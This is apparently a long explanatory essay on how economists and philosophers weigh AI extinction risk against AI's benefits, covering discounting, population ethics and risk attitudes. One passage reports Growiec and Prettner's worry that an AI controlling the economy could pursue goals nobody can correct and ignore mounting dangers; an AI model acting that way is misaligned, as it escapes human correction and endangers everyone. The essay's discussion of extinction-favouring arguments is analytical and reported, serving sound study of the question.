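Longer lives avoid the ceiling because they add years of life rather than consumption within each year. At a curvature of 2, halving mortality with no extra growth would justify a risk of 26 per cent, so longevity accounts for nearly all of the 29 per cent in the table. Ending death altogether would raise the acceptable risk to only 54 per cent, even if consumption also became infinite. That is far below the 97 per cent in Bostrom's simplest model, mainly because Jones's planner discounts the future.

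### Why population size cancels

In the first model, the population *N* appears in the formula for total welfare but not in the stopping rule, because it multiplies the gains and the losses equally. A planner acting for eight billion people therefore stops in the same year as an individual looking after their own interests. The discount rate also cancels, because survivors enjoy their higher consumption for as long as the future lasts.

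So adding up welfare changes the decision only when people have unequal amounts at stake. Suppose half of humanity consumes as much as the average American and the other half a tenth as much, everyone has log utility, and the AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The richer half would never start the AI. The poorer half, for whom a year of life is worth only 3.7 years of consumption, would run it for 13 years and accept a 23 per cent risk of extinction. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would run it for a year and a half and accept a 3 per cent risk.

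People with the same income can also differ in how much risk they tolerate. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to take risks than the average person.

Adding up welfare also matters when the planner counts people who are not yet alive. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a selfish person with someone who cares about a line of descendants. If the yearly risk of ordinary death is *m* and that of extinction is *M*, the selfish person discounts the future at roughly *m* + *M* and does not care which one kills them. Someone who values a family line of constant size discounts only at *M*, because new members replace those who die.

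By the same reasoning, halving mortality is worth a great deal to each living person but nothing to a planner who adds up welfare over a population of constant size. In Jones's second model, halving mortality raises total welfare because births continue at the same rate, so the population grows faster. If births fell in line with deaths, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at a curvature of 2 would drop from 30 per cent back to 7.

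With births unchanged, a planner who gives more weight to future people may accept either less risk or much more, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 falls from 7 to 3 per cent if AI brings only infinite consumption, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI also halves mortality. Jones argues that this greater tolerance for risk doesn't depend on endless population growth. If the same number of people were born each year and lived twice as long, a planner who didn't discount at all would still accept a 50 per cent risk. That is much less than 91 per cent, so faster population growth accounts for a good part of the higher figure.

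The planner and the individual would also disagree if people minded dying together more than dying separately. Jones's model, like Bostrom's, gives no extra weight to people dying together, though Jones acknowledges that many people's instincts are more cautious.

### From small risks to extinction

The $10 million value of a life comes from people's choices about small risks. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies it to larger ones. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American income of about $85,000. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 50 per cent risk would be worth $5 million, which few people could pay. The $10 million figure is therefore useful for valuing small changes in risk but becomes unreliable when the risk is large.

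Suppose two people have the same income and both value a year of life at six years of consumption, but one has log utility and the other has utility with a curvature of 2. Each would require a permanent 0.06 per cent rise in consumption to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death, so their responses to small risks would not distinguish them. To accept a 15 per cent risk, the person with log utility would require almost three times their present consumption. The other person would refuse any amount, because even infinite wealth would raise their welfare by only a sixth.

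The acceptable risk of extinction therefore depends on the curvature, which economists estimate from decisions about ordinary amounts of money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that most estimates are above 1. But it warns that people's wish to keep their consumption steady over time may reveal little about their willingness to risk extinction.

Nobody has observed the ceiling on welfare either. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that someone with infinite wealth today can live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, because they can buy things that did not exist then. New inventions might keep raising the ceiling. If AI doubled the ceiling in Jones's second model, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at a curvature of 2 would rise from 7 to 54 per cent, without any change in how people treat small risks today.

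Even so, the measured value of a life is a useful check on these models. In their paper on p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly terrible, Growiec and Prettner reach far stricter limits on risk than Jones. Their planner compares 30 per cent yearly growth after an AI takes control of the economy with 1.75 per cent if none does, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. With log utility, the planner would accept a 45 per cent risk of immediate extinction. With a utility curvature of 1.5, which they think realistic, the figure is 0.28 per cent, and at 2 it is about one in 90,000.

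Much of this difference comes from how they value life. They assign zero welfare to a life at bare subsistence, and their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. An average American life would then be worth around $700 million. If we keep their other assumptions but use Jones's six years, the acceptable risk is about 16 per cent at a curvature of 1.5 and 8 per cent at a curvature of 2. Their conclusion that a planner would avoid AI unless it was almost completely safe therefore depends on a value of life far above what people's own choices suggest.

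They also consider extinction that comes long after the launch, which Jones leaves out. At a curvature of 1.5, their planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years later. This is almost the same finding as the 0.28 per cent, because a 3 per cent discount rate gives welfare 196 years from now 0.28 per cent of the weight of welfare today. With log utility, the planner would accept certain extinction after 42 years. Few people would agree to that, which is a reason to doubt that such a discount rate suits decisions about extinction.

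### Paying to reduce the risk

If developers are going to build AI in any case, the planner can still decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones takes the Covid-19 pandemic as a rough guide. Americans gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent.

In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that, if only people alive now are counted, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. A rough formula that ignores how painful such large sacrifices become gives 40 per cent of GDP.

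Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up even more. With log utility and 30 per cent growth, the planner would sacrifice 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. Consumption growing at 30 per cent a year increases eightfold in about seven years, so the sacrifice amounts to delaying the boom by that long.

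Population size affects how much safety is worth paying for. To someone who values their own life at $10 million, a project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $10. If the project costs $1 billion, no ordinary person will fund it alone. But it is worth $3.3 billion to 330 million Americans together, so a planner would fund it even if everyone were selfish. A purely self-interested population can therefore agree on how much risk to accept and still spend far too little on reducing it.

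In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner give another reason why people may spend too little. The more likely extinction seems, the less weight people give to the future and the less they will pay to protect it. In Jones's model, by contrast, doubling the risk from 1 to 2 per cent raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 23.2 per cent of GDP. Both can be right. A greater risk that nobody can reduce makes the future less worth saving, but Jones varies a risk that spending can partly remove, so people have more reason to spend when it rises.

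### Waiting, and the risk of standing still

Jones's second model, like Bostrom's simplest one, compares acting now with never acting. According to Jones's summary, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) shows that delaying a technology with large costs and benefits can be best if the costs are irreversible. Extinction is the extreme case, because society could not withdraw the technology if things went badly.

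In Jones's second model, a very small improvement in safety is enough to justify waiting. At a curvature of 2, a planner who expects 10 per cent growth would rather adopt AI at a 4 per cent risk of extinction than never adopt it, but would prefer to wait a year if that lowered the risk by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. If AI would also halve mortality and the risk was 20 per cent, a reduction of about a quarter of a point would be enough. Bostrom's average person, who has more to lose by waiting, would need a reduction of about two points to justify waiting.

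Houlden originally found much less reason to pause, concluding that a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and the planner either had a low discount rate or valued great wealth highly. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, a pause is worthwhile in some cases where it was not before.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, stagnation leaves humanity exposed to them. Suppose the world faces a 0.2 per cent yearly risk until it develops some protective technology. The total risk is 18 per cent if that takes 100 years, but under 10 per cent if faster progress cuts the time to 50 years.

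Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. At a curvature of 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from six years' worth of consumption to 13, so people would give up about twice as large a share of their consumption for the same reduction in risk. Risk may therefore rise as technology advances, then fall as richer societies spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar theory about pollution. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

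An earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), makes this case for speeding up all technology. The case is weaker for rushing a single technology that is itself the main source of danger, as AI is in Jones's models. It also depends on someone being able to make the richer world safer. Growiec and Prettner worry that an AI in control of the economy might have goals that nobody could correct, and might ignore dangers that grew with consumption. If the yearly risk of extinction kept rising with consumption, their planner, at a curvature of 1.5, would reject AI unless consumption had almost no effect on that risk.

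## Whether people who may never exist count

The planners in these economic models discount the future, so people born centuries from now barely affect their decisions. If those people counted as much as anyone alive today, they would dominate the calculation, because nearly everyone who might ever live is still unborn. Derek Parfit made the best-known case for counting them in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He expected most people to think the opposite, and psychologists have since tested that prediction.

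With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill about 7.9 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild. Parfit thought extinction would be much worse because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the second war might prevent nearly all of human history. If the population recovered to eight billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be about 100 million births a year, or 10¹⁷ in a billion years, which is more than 12 million times the number killed in the first war.

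This arithmetic matters only if those people count. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, which he had not finished when he died, Parfit (2017) imagines that we could all live for a thousand years by a method that left us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Nobody is worse off, since the living get what they wanted and nobody else ever exists. Parfit thought this would probably be much worse than carrying on, given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years. But he granted that the opposite view is not obviously mistaken, because we may doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one.

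### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many potential lives are lost when humanity is slow to develop advanced technology and settle space. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ could live there at once, and more than ten trillion lives would be lost with every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second, assuming that a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷.

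Bostrom advises total utilitarians to put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else, including developing technology sooner. He argues that galaxies last for billions of years, while nobody could realistically delay technology by more than years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of its value, the same expected loss as an extra percentage point of existential risk.

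This argument requires a very low discount rate on future welfare. Bostrom says that it still holds with some discounting, but not at the rates economists use. If a planner discounts welfare at 1 per cent a year, postponing the whole future by one year loses about 1 per cent of its value. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of roughly one year instead of ten million.

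Bostrom also asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. If nobody now alive will survive to see the settlement of space, each living person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. With six billion people alive in 2003, he considers that a disaster of the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important, but would not automatically come before everything else.

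However, he thinks it would be unwise to assume there is less than a 1 per cent chance that some living people will survive that long. They might then enjoy billions of years of life with greatly expanded minds. If extra years and mental powers don't lose their value, even a 1 per cent chance of this outweighs the 40 years. A person-affecting utilitarian must then weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age, and so has a strong reason to want technology to arrive quickly.

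The main idea of Bostrom's 2026 paper was therefore already present in 2003. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his 2014 book, also lists the person-affecting perspective as a reason to favour speed. The 2026 paper departs less from his earlier thinking than Häggström suggests.

### A 50-year wait under both views

Suppose that humanity can build superintelligence now at a 20 per cent risk of extinction, or wait 50 years and build it at a 10 per cent risk. If they build now, and we use the 40 and 1,400 remaining years of Bostrom's 2026 model, each living person can expect

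0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years

If they wait, each can expect about 28.5 years of life during the wait. They have a 28.7 per cent chance of surviving all 50 years, and then a 90 per cent chance of a successful launch. Their total is

28.5 + 0.287 × 0.9 × 1,400 ≈ 390 years

Waiting therefore reduces each living person's life expectancy by about 730 years. A person-affecting view that adds up expected years strongly favours building now, and would do so even if waiting removed the risk completely, because each person could then expect only 430 years. The timing formula also implies that living people should launch at once when safety improves this slowly and the risk starts at 20 per cent.

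For eight billion people, the loss is about 5.8 trillion years of life. On the total view, we must compare this with the future lives that the extra safety would protect. If *N* future people would each live 80 years, reducing the risk by ten percentage points saves 0.1 × 80 × *N* years in expectation. That equals the loss to the living when *N* is about 730 billion.

A population of eight billion with 80-year lives would take about 7,300 years to produce that many people. The total view can therefore favour waiting even if people never reach other galaxies, but only if the future is long. Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good* puts the number of people in the next ten generations at 80 billion. Someone who counted those people fully, and nobody after them, would still build now. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, the total view would favour the 50-year wait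 even if waiting reduced the risk by only one in a million.

The example assumes that humanity will certainly build superintelligence after 50 years, that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime, and that future people lose nothing from the delay. It also ignores people born during the wait and treats every year of life as equally good. If 40 per cent of people now alive were still living in 50 years, which is more realistic, the break-even number would fall to about 580 billion. The oddest assumption is that future people live for 80 years while today's people would live for 1,400. If future people also lived for 1,400 years, about 42 billion of them would be enough to justify the wait.

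### Choosing who will exist

Parfit's main argument against the simplest person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. He imagines a woman who can conceive a child now or wait two months. A child conceived now would have a good life but die at 40 from a disease with no earlier effects. If she waits, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. Yet conceiving now would not be worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist.

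The same thing happens on a much larger scale. Suppose a community chooses a cheap energy policy that causes floods and droughts centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations everyone alive, including the people who later die in the floods, owes their existence to it. If an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for someone, the policy did not make things worse.

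Versions of the person-affecting view differ on whose interests count. Some count only people alive now. Others count everyone who will exist whichever option we choose, but because our choices affect who is born, this soon excludes almost everyone in the further future. Bostrom made this point in 2003, noting an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs. A third version counts everyone who will actually exist, so whose interests count depends on the decision itself. In his last paper, Parfit favours a "wide" version, which treats having a good life as a benefit to the person who has it, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Wide principles can therefore count future people while still explaining morality in terms of what is good for someone.

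The philosopher David Boonin accepts that choices like Clare's can make the world worse but denies that they are wrong, because they are worse for no one. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things much worse when some alternative would harm no one, violate no one's rights and have no other moral flaw. This reply works well in Clare's case, because she loses almost nothing by waiting two months. It doesn't settle the case of superintelligence, because waiting 50 years would deprive living people of most of the life they could otherwise expect.

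The non-identity problem also leaves open whether it is good to create additional people. Clare will have one child either way, whereas extinction means that there are no more people. So someone could hold that, for any given number of future people, it is better if their lives are better, but that the number itself doesn't matter. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a debate between utilitarian and non-utilitarian versions of himself, in which the non-utilitarian tries out this position.

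His utilitarian side answers with three possible worlds. In the first, five billion people have lives that rate 8 out of 10. In the second, those five billion have lives that rate 8.1, and another five billion have lives that rate 7. If adding people is neutral, the second world is better than the first. In the third, all ten billion have lives that rate 8, which seems better than the second because half the people gain much more than the other half lose. The third world should then be better than the first. But the only difference between them is that the third has five billion more people, so adding them can't have been neutral.

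This neutral position has strange implications for the eight people in our earlier example, whose 1,000 descendants would each live 80 years without the technology and 100 with it. If we compare each outcome with the future without the technology, success gives the descendants 20,000 extra years in total and extinction takes nothing from them, so the eight should accept a 98 per cent risk of extinction. If we instead compare each outcome with success, they should prefer even certain extinction to doing without the technology, because doing without it would leave 1,000 people with shorter lives than they could have had, while extinction would leave no descendants to be worse off.

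The total view has strange implications too. One, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Karnofsky's non-utilitarian side gives a harsher version, in which a world with 10¹⁸ people in terrible suffering would be better than one with 10¹⁸ flourishing people if the first also contained enough people with mediocre but worthwhile lives. Philosophers have proved that no theory can avoid every conclusion of this kind, so one such conclusion does not refute either side of the debate.

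The Repugnant Conclusion is also a weaker objection to preventing extinction than to the total view, because someone can deny that barely worthwhile lives add value and still think that good lives do. If only the years beyond 40 in each future life counted, the break-even number in the 50-year example would double to about 1.5 trillion.

### Happy and miserable lives

Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer terribly throughout life. Far fewer think we have a duty to create a child because the child would be happy. Philosophers use the term "the asymmetry" for accepting the first claim and rejecting the second. Jan Narveson expressed the second half in a 1973 essay, where he favoured making existing people happy but was neutral about creating happy people.

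Karnofsky's utilitarian side imagines that humanity, if it survives, has a 99 per cent chance of a flourishing civilisation and a 1 per cent chance of an equally large and horrible dystopia. If, as the asymmetry holds, miserable lives are bad and happy lives are merely neutral, the future can only make things worse, and extinction would be good. Even a flourishing civilisation would contain some people who wished they had never existed. If one in 10,000 of Parfit's 10¹⁷ future people were miserable, there would be ten trillion of them, more than a thousand times the present population.

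Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore can't adopt the advice in Bostrom's 2026 paper unchanged, because his models leave out all future people, including those who would be miserable. If miserable future people count, their large numbers again outweigh the interests of people alive now, but in favour of extinction.

One response is to let happy lives cancel out miserable ones but never make a future better than an empty one, so that a mostly happy civilisation would be neutral overall. This helps with Karnofsky's gamble only if happy lives in one possible future can cancel out misery in another. Otherwise the 1 per cent chance of dystopia still makes extinction preferable. Karnofsky's utilitarian side instead says that a flourishing civilisation is at least 1 per cent as good as the dystopia is bad. If so, a flourishing future of 10¹⁸ people has enormous positive value.

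### Outvoting the living

Matthew Barnett, who argues online for faster AI development, rejects any view that lets possible people override those alive today. He thinks pausing AI would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. If more than 10²³ potential people each have significant moral weight, he says, the billions now alive become "a rounding error", and he finds that stance ghastly. He admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, but says he would reject the argument from potential people even if he thought the risk was higher.

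Barnett also objects that claims about what may happen in millions of years are highly speculative. That is true of the 10²³ figure, but the case for waiting in our example needs only 730 billion expected lives. A 1 per cent chance that humanity will last for a million years at its present size gives a trillion. To conclude that we should build now, Barnett therefore has to give future people less weight than the living, not just doubt the numbers.

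His complaint about rounding errors is partly unfair. The total view gives each living person the same weight as each future person, so it doesn't treat the living as worthless, just as a national election doesn't treat a single voter as worthless. But he is right that the view could require everyone now alive to give up centuries of expected life for a reduction in risk too small to measure, a sacrifice that many people who care about the future would refuse to make.

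Bostrom's critic argued that person-affecting reasoning would also have required earlier generations to gamble humanity's existence. If so, its demands are equally unacceptable. Suppose that a technology extends people's remaining lives by half but carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction. Each person's expected years rise by 5 per cent, so a view that counts only their years favours using it. If ten generations in a row took that risk, humanity would have less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving.

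The fact that no earlier generation had such a technology doesn't make the advice any better. A defender could reply that if our ancestors had gambled and lost, we would not have been worse off, because we would never have existed. This is consistent, but it implies that nothing since the Middle Ages counts as a reason for medieval people to have refused. Karnofsky, arguing the utilitarian side, asks us to imagine that someone had made great sacrifices to save our ancestors a thousand years ago. Most of us would think that our own lives were part of the good that person did.

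### Giving future people some weight

If neither extreme is acceptable, we could count future people for less than the living. Parfit describes a "Two-Tier View", on which we have reasons to avoid bad effects on future people, but weaker reasons when those effects are worse for no particular person. He rejected this view and thought it made no difference whether particular people were worse off. The view is about how good future lives are, so applying it to whether those lives happen at all is a further step.

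Giving future lives modestly less weight changes little. If a future life counts for a hundredth of a present one, the 50-year wait is worthwhile once 73 trillion lives are at stake, a total that would take about 730,000 years to reach at today's population. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, a future life would have to count for less than about one part in 137,000 of a present one for building now to be the better choice. It is hard to see why anyone who thought future lives mattered at all would choose so small a weight, except to avoid concluding that waiting is better.

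A cap on the total value of future people works better. Karnofsky's non-utilitarian side suggests that extra lives might matter up to some point and then matter less. In our example, ten percentage points of safety are worth the wait only if the future is worth at least five times as much as 1,400-year lives for everyone now alive. Someone who set the cap below that level would build now, however many future people there might be. The utilitarian side objects that a large enough quantity of any real benefit should be able to outweigh anything else. Anyone who defends a cap also has to explain why one more happy life is worth less just because many other happy people live in distant centuries.

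Karnofsky ends up sympathetic to both sides. If these arguments were the only ones for reducing existential risk, he would spend a sizeable part of a billion-dollar budget on reducing it, but probably not most of the money. He cares about the risk from AI mainly because he thinks it is very large and neglected, which would make it important even on much lower estimates of how many people it affects. He is less sure that very small risks would deserve the same attention.

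### Preventing extinction for the sake of the living

Governments may not have to decide how much future people matter before they spend money on safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk from these three sources at 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent in the next decade. On these figures, an American alive today has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

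They propose a programme that includes better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

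At these prices, the programme is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 0.08 if we count only Americans now alive. If the total risk were smaller than that, even removing all of it would not justify the cost. More realistically, the programme might remove a fixed share of the existing risk. A reduction of 0.1 points is about a twentieth of the 1.85 per cent, and at that rate the programme would be worthwhile for living Americans if the initial risk was at least 1.4 per cent a decade. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of half a point is more likely, in which case an initial risk of about 0.3 per cent would be enough.

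The estimated size of the reduction in risk is the weakest part of the argument. They support the 0.1-percentage-point figure by saying that the programme would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds that fit our evidence, which they call a low bar. They are cautious elsewhere, ignoring lives saved in other countries and assuming that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end.

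They think that democratic governments should not base policy on the overwhelming value of future generations, because that argument would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much safety, because the best measures come first and later ones add less. For example, suppose that a pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the other as well removes only another quarter. Someone who holds the total view would still consider that last quarter of a point worth an immense sacrifice.

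The remaining difference is clearest for refuges in which a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save hardly any of the people now alive, so cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them unless it includes what people would pay for the sake of humanity's future. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

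This argument works because the programme's main cost is money. When safety measures would delay a large extension of people's lives, the interests of living people can favour accepting the risk. In Bostrom's original timing model, a reduction in risk of two percentage points would justify waiting another year. That reduction is larger than the entire risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the next decade.

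## When adding up welfare favours a gamble with extinction

On the total view, the 50-year wait was worthwhile because it only postponed a vast future. But if refusing a risk means losing a much better future for good, the total view can favour taking the risk.

Suppose humanity can keep an ordinary future worth V₀, or take a gamble that leads to a better future worth V₁ with probability 1 − *x* and to extinction with probability *x*. If extinction is worth zero, a planner who maximises expected total welfare accepts the gamble whenever

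(1 − x) × V₁ > V₀

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − V₀/V₁. That is 50 per cent for a future twice as good, 90 per cent for one ten times as good and 99.9 per cent for one a thousand times as good. The rule for a single person's lifespan had the same form, but a civilisation can grow far more than a lifespan can. If people settled a thousand star systems and filled each as fully as they would have filled this one, their future would be a thousand times as large.

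Refusing a gamble today doesn't usually rule out a safer attempt later. If refusing leaves a probability *q* of reaching the better future without risk, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls to (1 − q) × (1 − V₀/V₁). If the better future is a thousand times as good, that is just under 50 per cent when *q* is one half, and about 10 per cent when *q* is 90 per cent. But someone who counted as many future lives as Bostrom did in "Astronomical Waste" could still decide to launch superintelligence at a very high risk of extinction, if they thought that a ban on it would last for ever and that humanity would achieve far less without it.

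### Double or nothing

The economist Tyler Cowen put an extreme version of this choice to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an early 2022 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Cowen asked whether a Benthamite, meaning a utilitarian who simply adds up happiness, should be risk-neutral about social welfare, ranking gambles by their expected value alone. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

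Each round multiplies the expected total by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so a risk-neutral player always has a reason to play again.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Number of Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is 22 per cent higher, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in 840. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything. Cowen compared this to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin-flipping game has an infinite expected prize even though it nearly always pays very little. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

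When FTX collapsed that November, Tsipursky (2022) took this exchange as proof that Bankman-Fried was willing to bet the world over and over. The transcript is a little less clear-cut. Bankman-Fried never gave a plain yes, and he assumed that the two Earths would be in universes that don't interact, because otherwise humanity might have settled the second one anyway. As with the probability *q* above, a gamble is worth less if you could get the prize without it. He also asked how anyone could know that the odds were real, and accepted only the "pure hypothetical". Later he said that expected values stop making sense when some outcomes are infinitely good, and that he knew of nobody who had thought about this and felt happy with the result.

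None of these qualifications gives a risk-neutral utilitarian a reason to refuse the game as Cowen described it. In the same interview, Bankman-Fried said life extension didn't seem to him like the most pressing problem, and he agreed with Cowen that it is cheaper to replace people with new births than to keep them alive. So he gives little weight to the longer lives that justify the gamble in Bostrom's 2026 models, and a great deal to the size of the future.

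### A ceiling on value

Most people would refuse to gamble with extinction even once. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the research group Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives, without war or environmental destruction. It seems intuitive to Forethought's researchers that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. A planner who adds up welfare would take the gamble if the better future were more than a thousand times as good as the utopia.

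One way to avoid this is to let the value of a future rise with its total welfare but never pass a ceiling, as Jones's bounded utility does for consumption. Suppose a future *s* times as large as the ordinary one is worth s/(s + c), which approaches 1 as *s* grows. A planner who uses this formula plays double or nothing only while their world has less than 2 per cent of the highest possible value. If *c* is 1, the ordinary future is already halfway to the ceiling, so they refuse the first round. If *c* is 1,000, they play five rounds, which leaves a 3.5 per cent chance that anything survives. The ceiling therefore rules out reckless gambles only if it is low.

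A ceiling also makes our choices depend on people we cannot affect. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of alien civilisations. If there are many, the universe already contains so much welfare that humanity's fate hardly changes the total. A curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the planner acts much like someone who adds up welfare and may again accept double-or-nothing gambles. It seems absurd that we should have to find out about aliens before deciding whether to risk human extinction.

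It is also much harder to believe in a limit on how bad things can get than in a limit on how good they can get. Making a wonderful society ten times larger may not make it ten times better, but a hell with ten times as many victims does seem about ten times as bad. If good is capped near common-sense utopia and bad is not capped, the worst possible future is astronomically worse than the best one is good. Forethought estimates that about 10²² star systems are within reach. On this view, if there is more than one chance in 10²² that someone will fill them all with suffering, humanity's survival has negative expected value, and promoting extinction might be one of the best things anyone could do.

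### Ignoring small chances

Another response is to stop maximising expected value and ignore very unlikely outcomes, such as those with a probability below one in 1,000. Someone who followed this rule would refuse a package of eleven rounds, because it has only a 0.06 per cent chance of leaving anything. But if Cowen offered the rounds one at a time, they would accept all eleven, because each would have a 51 per cent chance of success. The rule also allows a 99.8 per cent risk of extinction when the prize is large enough.

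### Giving bad outcomes more weight

A more developed alternative changes how much weight each outcome gets. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher called Sheila choosing between two nature reserves. At one she is certain to see 49 new species. At the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers more on average, but choosing the first seems reasonable. Diminishing returns can't explain that choice, because Sheila gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees.

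The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits this choice. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by R(p), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. Ordinary expected utility uses *p* itself. If R(p) is *p* raised to a power *k* greater than 1, good outcomes get less weight and bad ones more. If *k* is 1.5, a 50 per cent chance gets a weight of 35 per cent, so Sheila's gamble is worth only about 35 species to her.

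Part of the case for such theories comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, uses a version with two choices. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, however they value money, but Buchak's theory allows them.

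A planner with even slight risk aversion of this kind, a *k* above about 1.03, would refuse double or nothing. Such risk aversion makes much less difference when the prize is enormous. If the better future is a thousand times as good, a planner with a *k* of 1.5 would still accept up to a 99 per cent risk of extinction, compared with 99.9 per cent for a risk-neutral planner.

### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

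Extinction has been the worst outcome in the gambles so far. Pettigrew considers a worse future, in which ten billion people at a time suffer for a billion years, perhaps as the slaves of a small oligarchy. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life and assumes that the worst suffering is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. The last column below applies a *k* of 1.5 to his figures.

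| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
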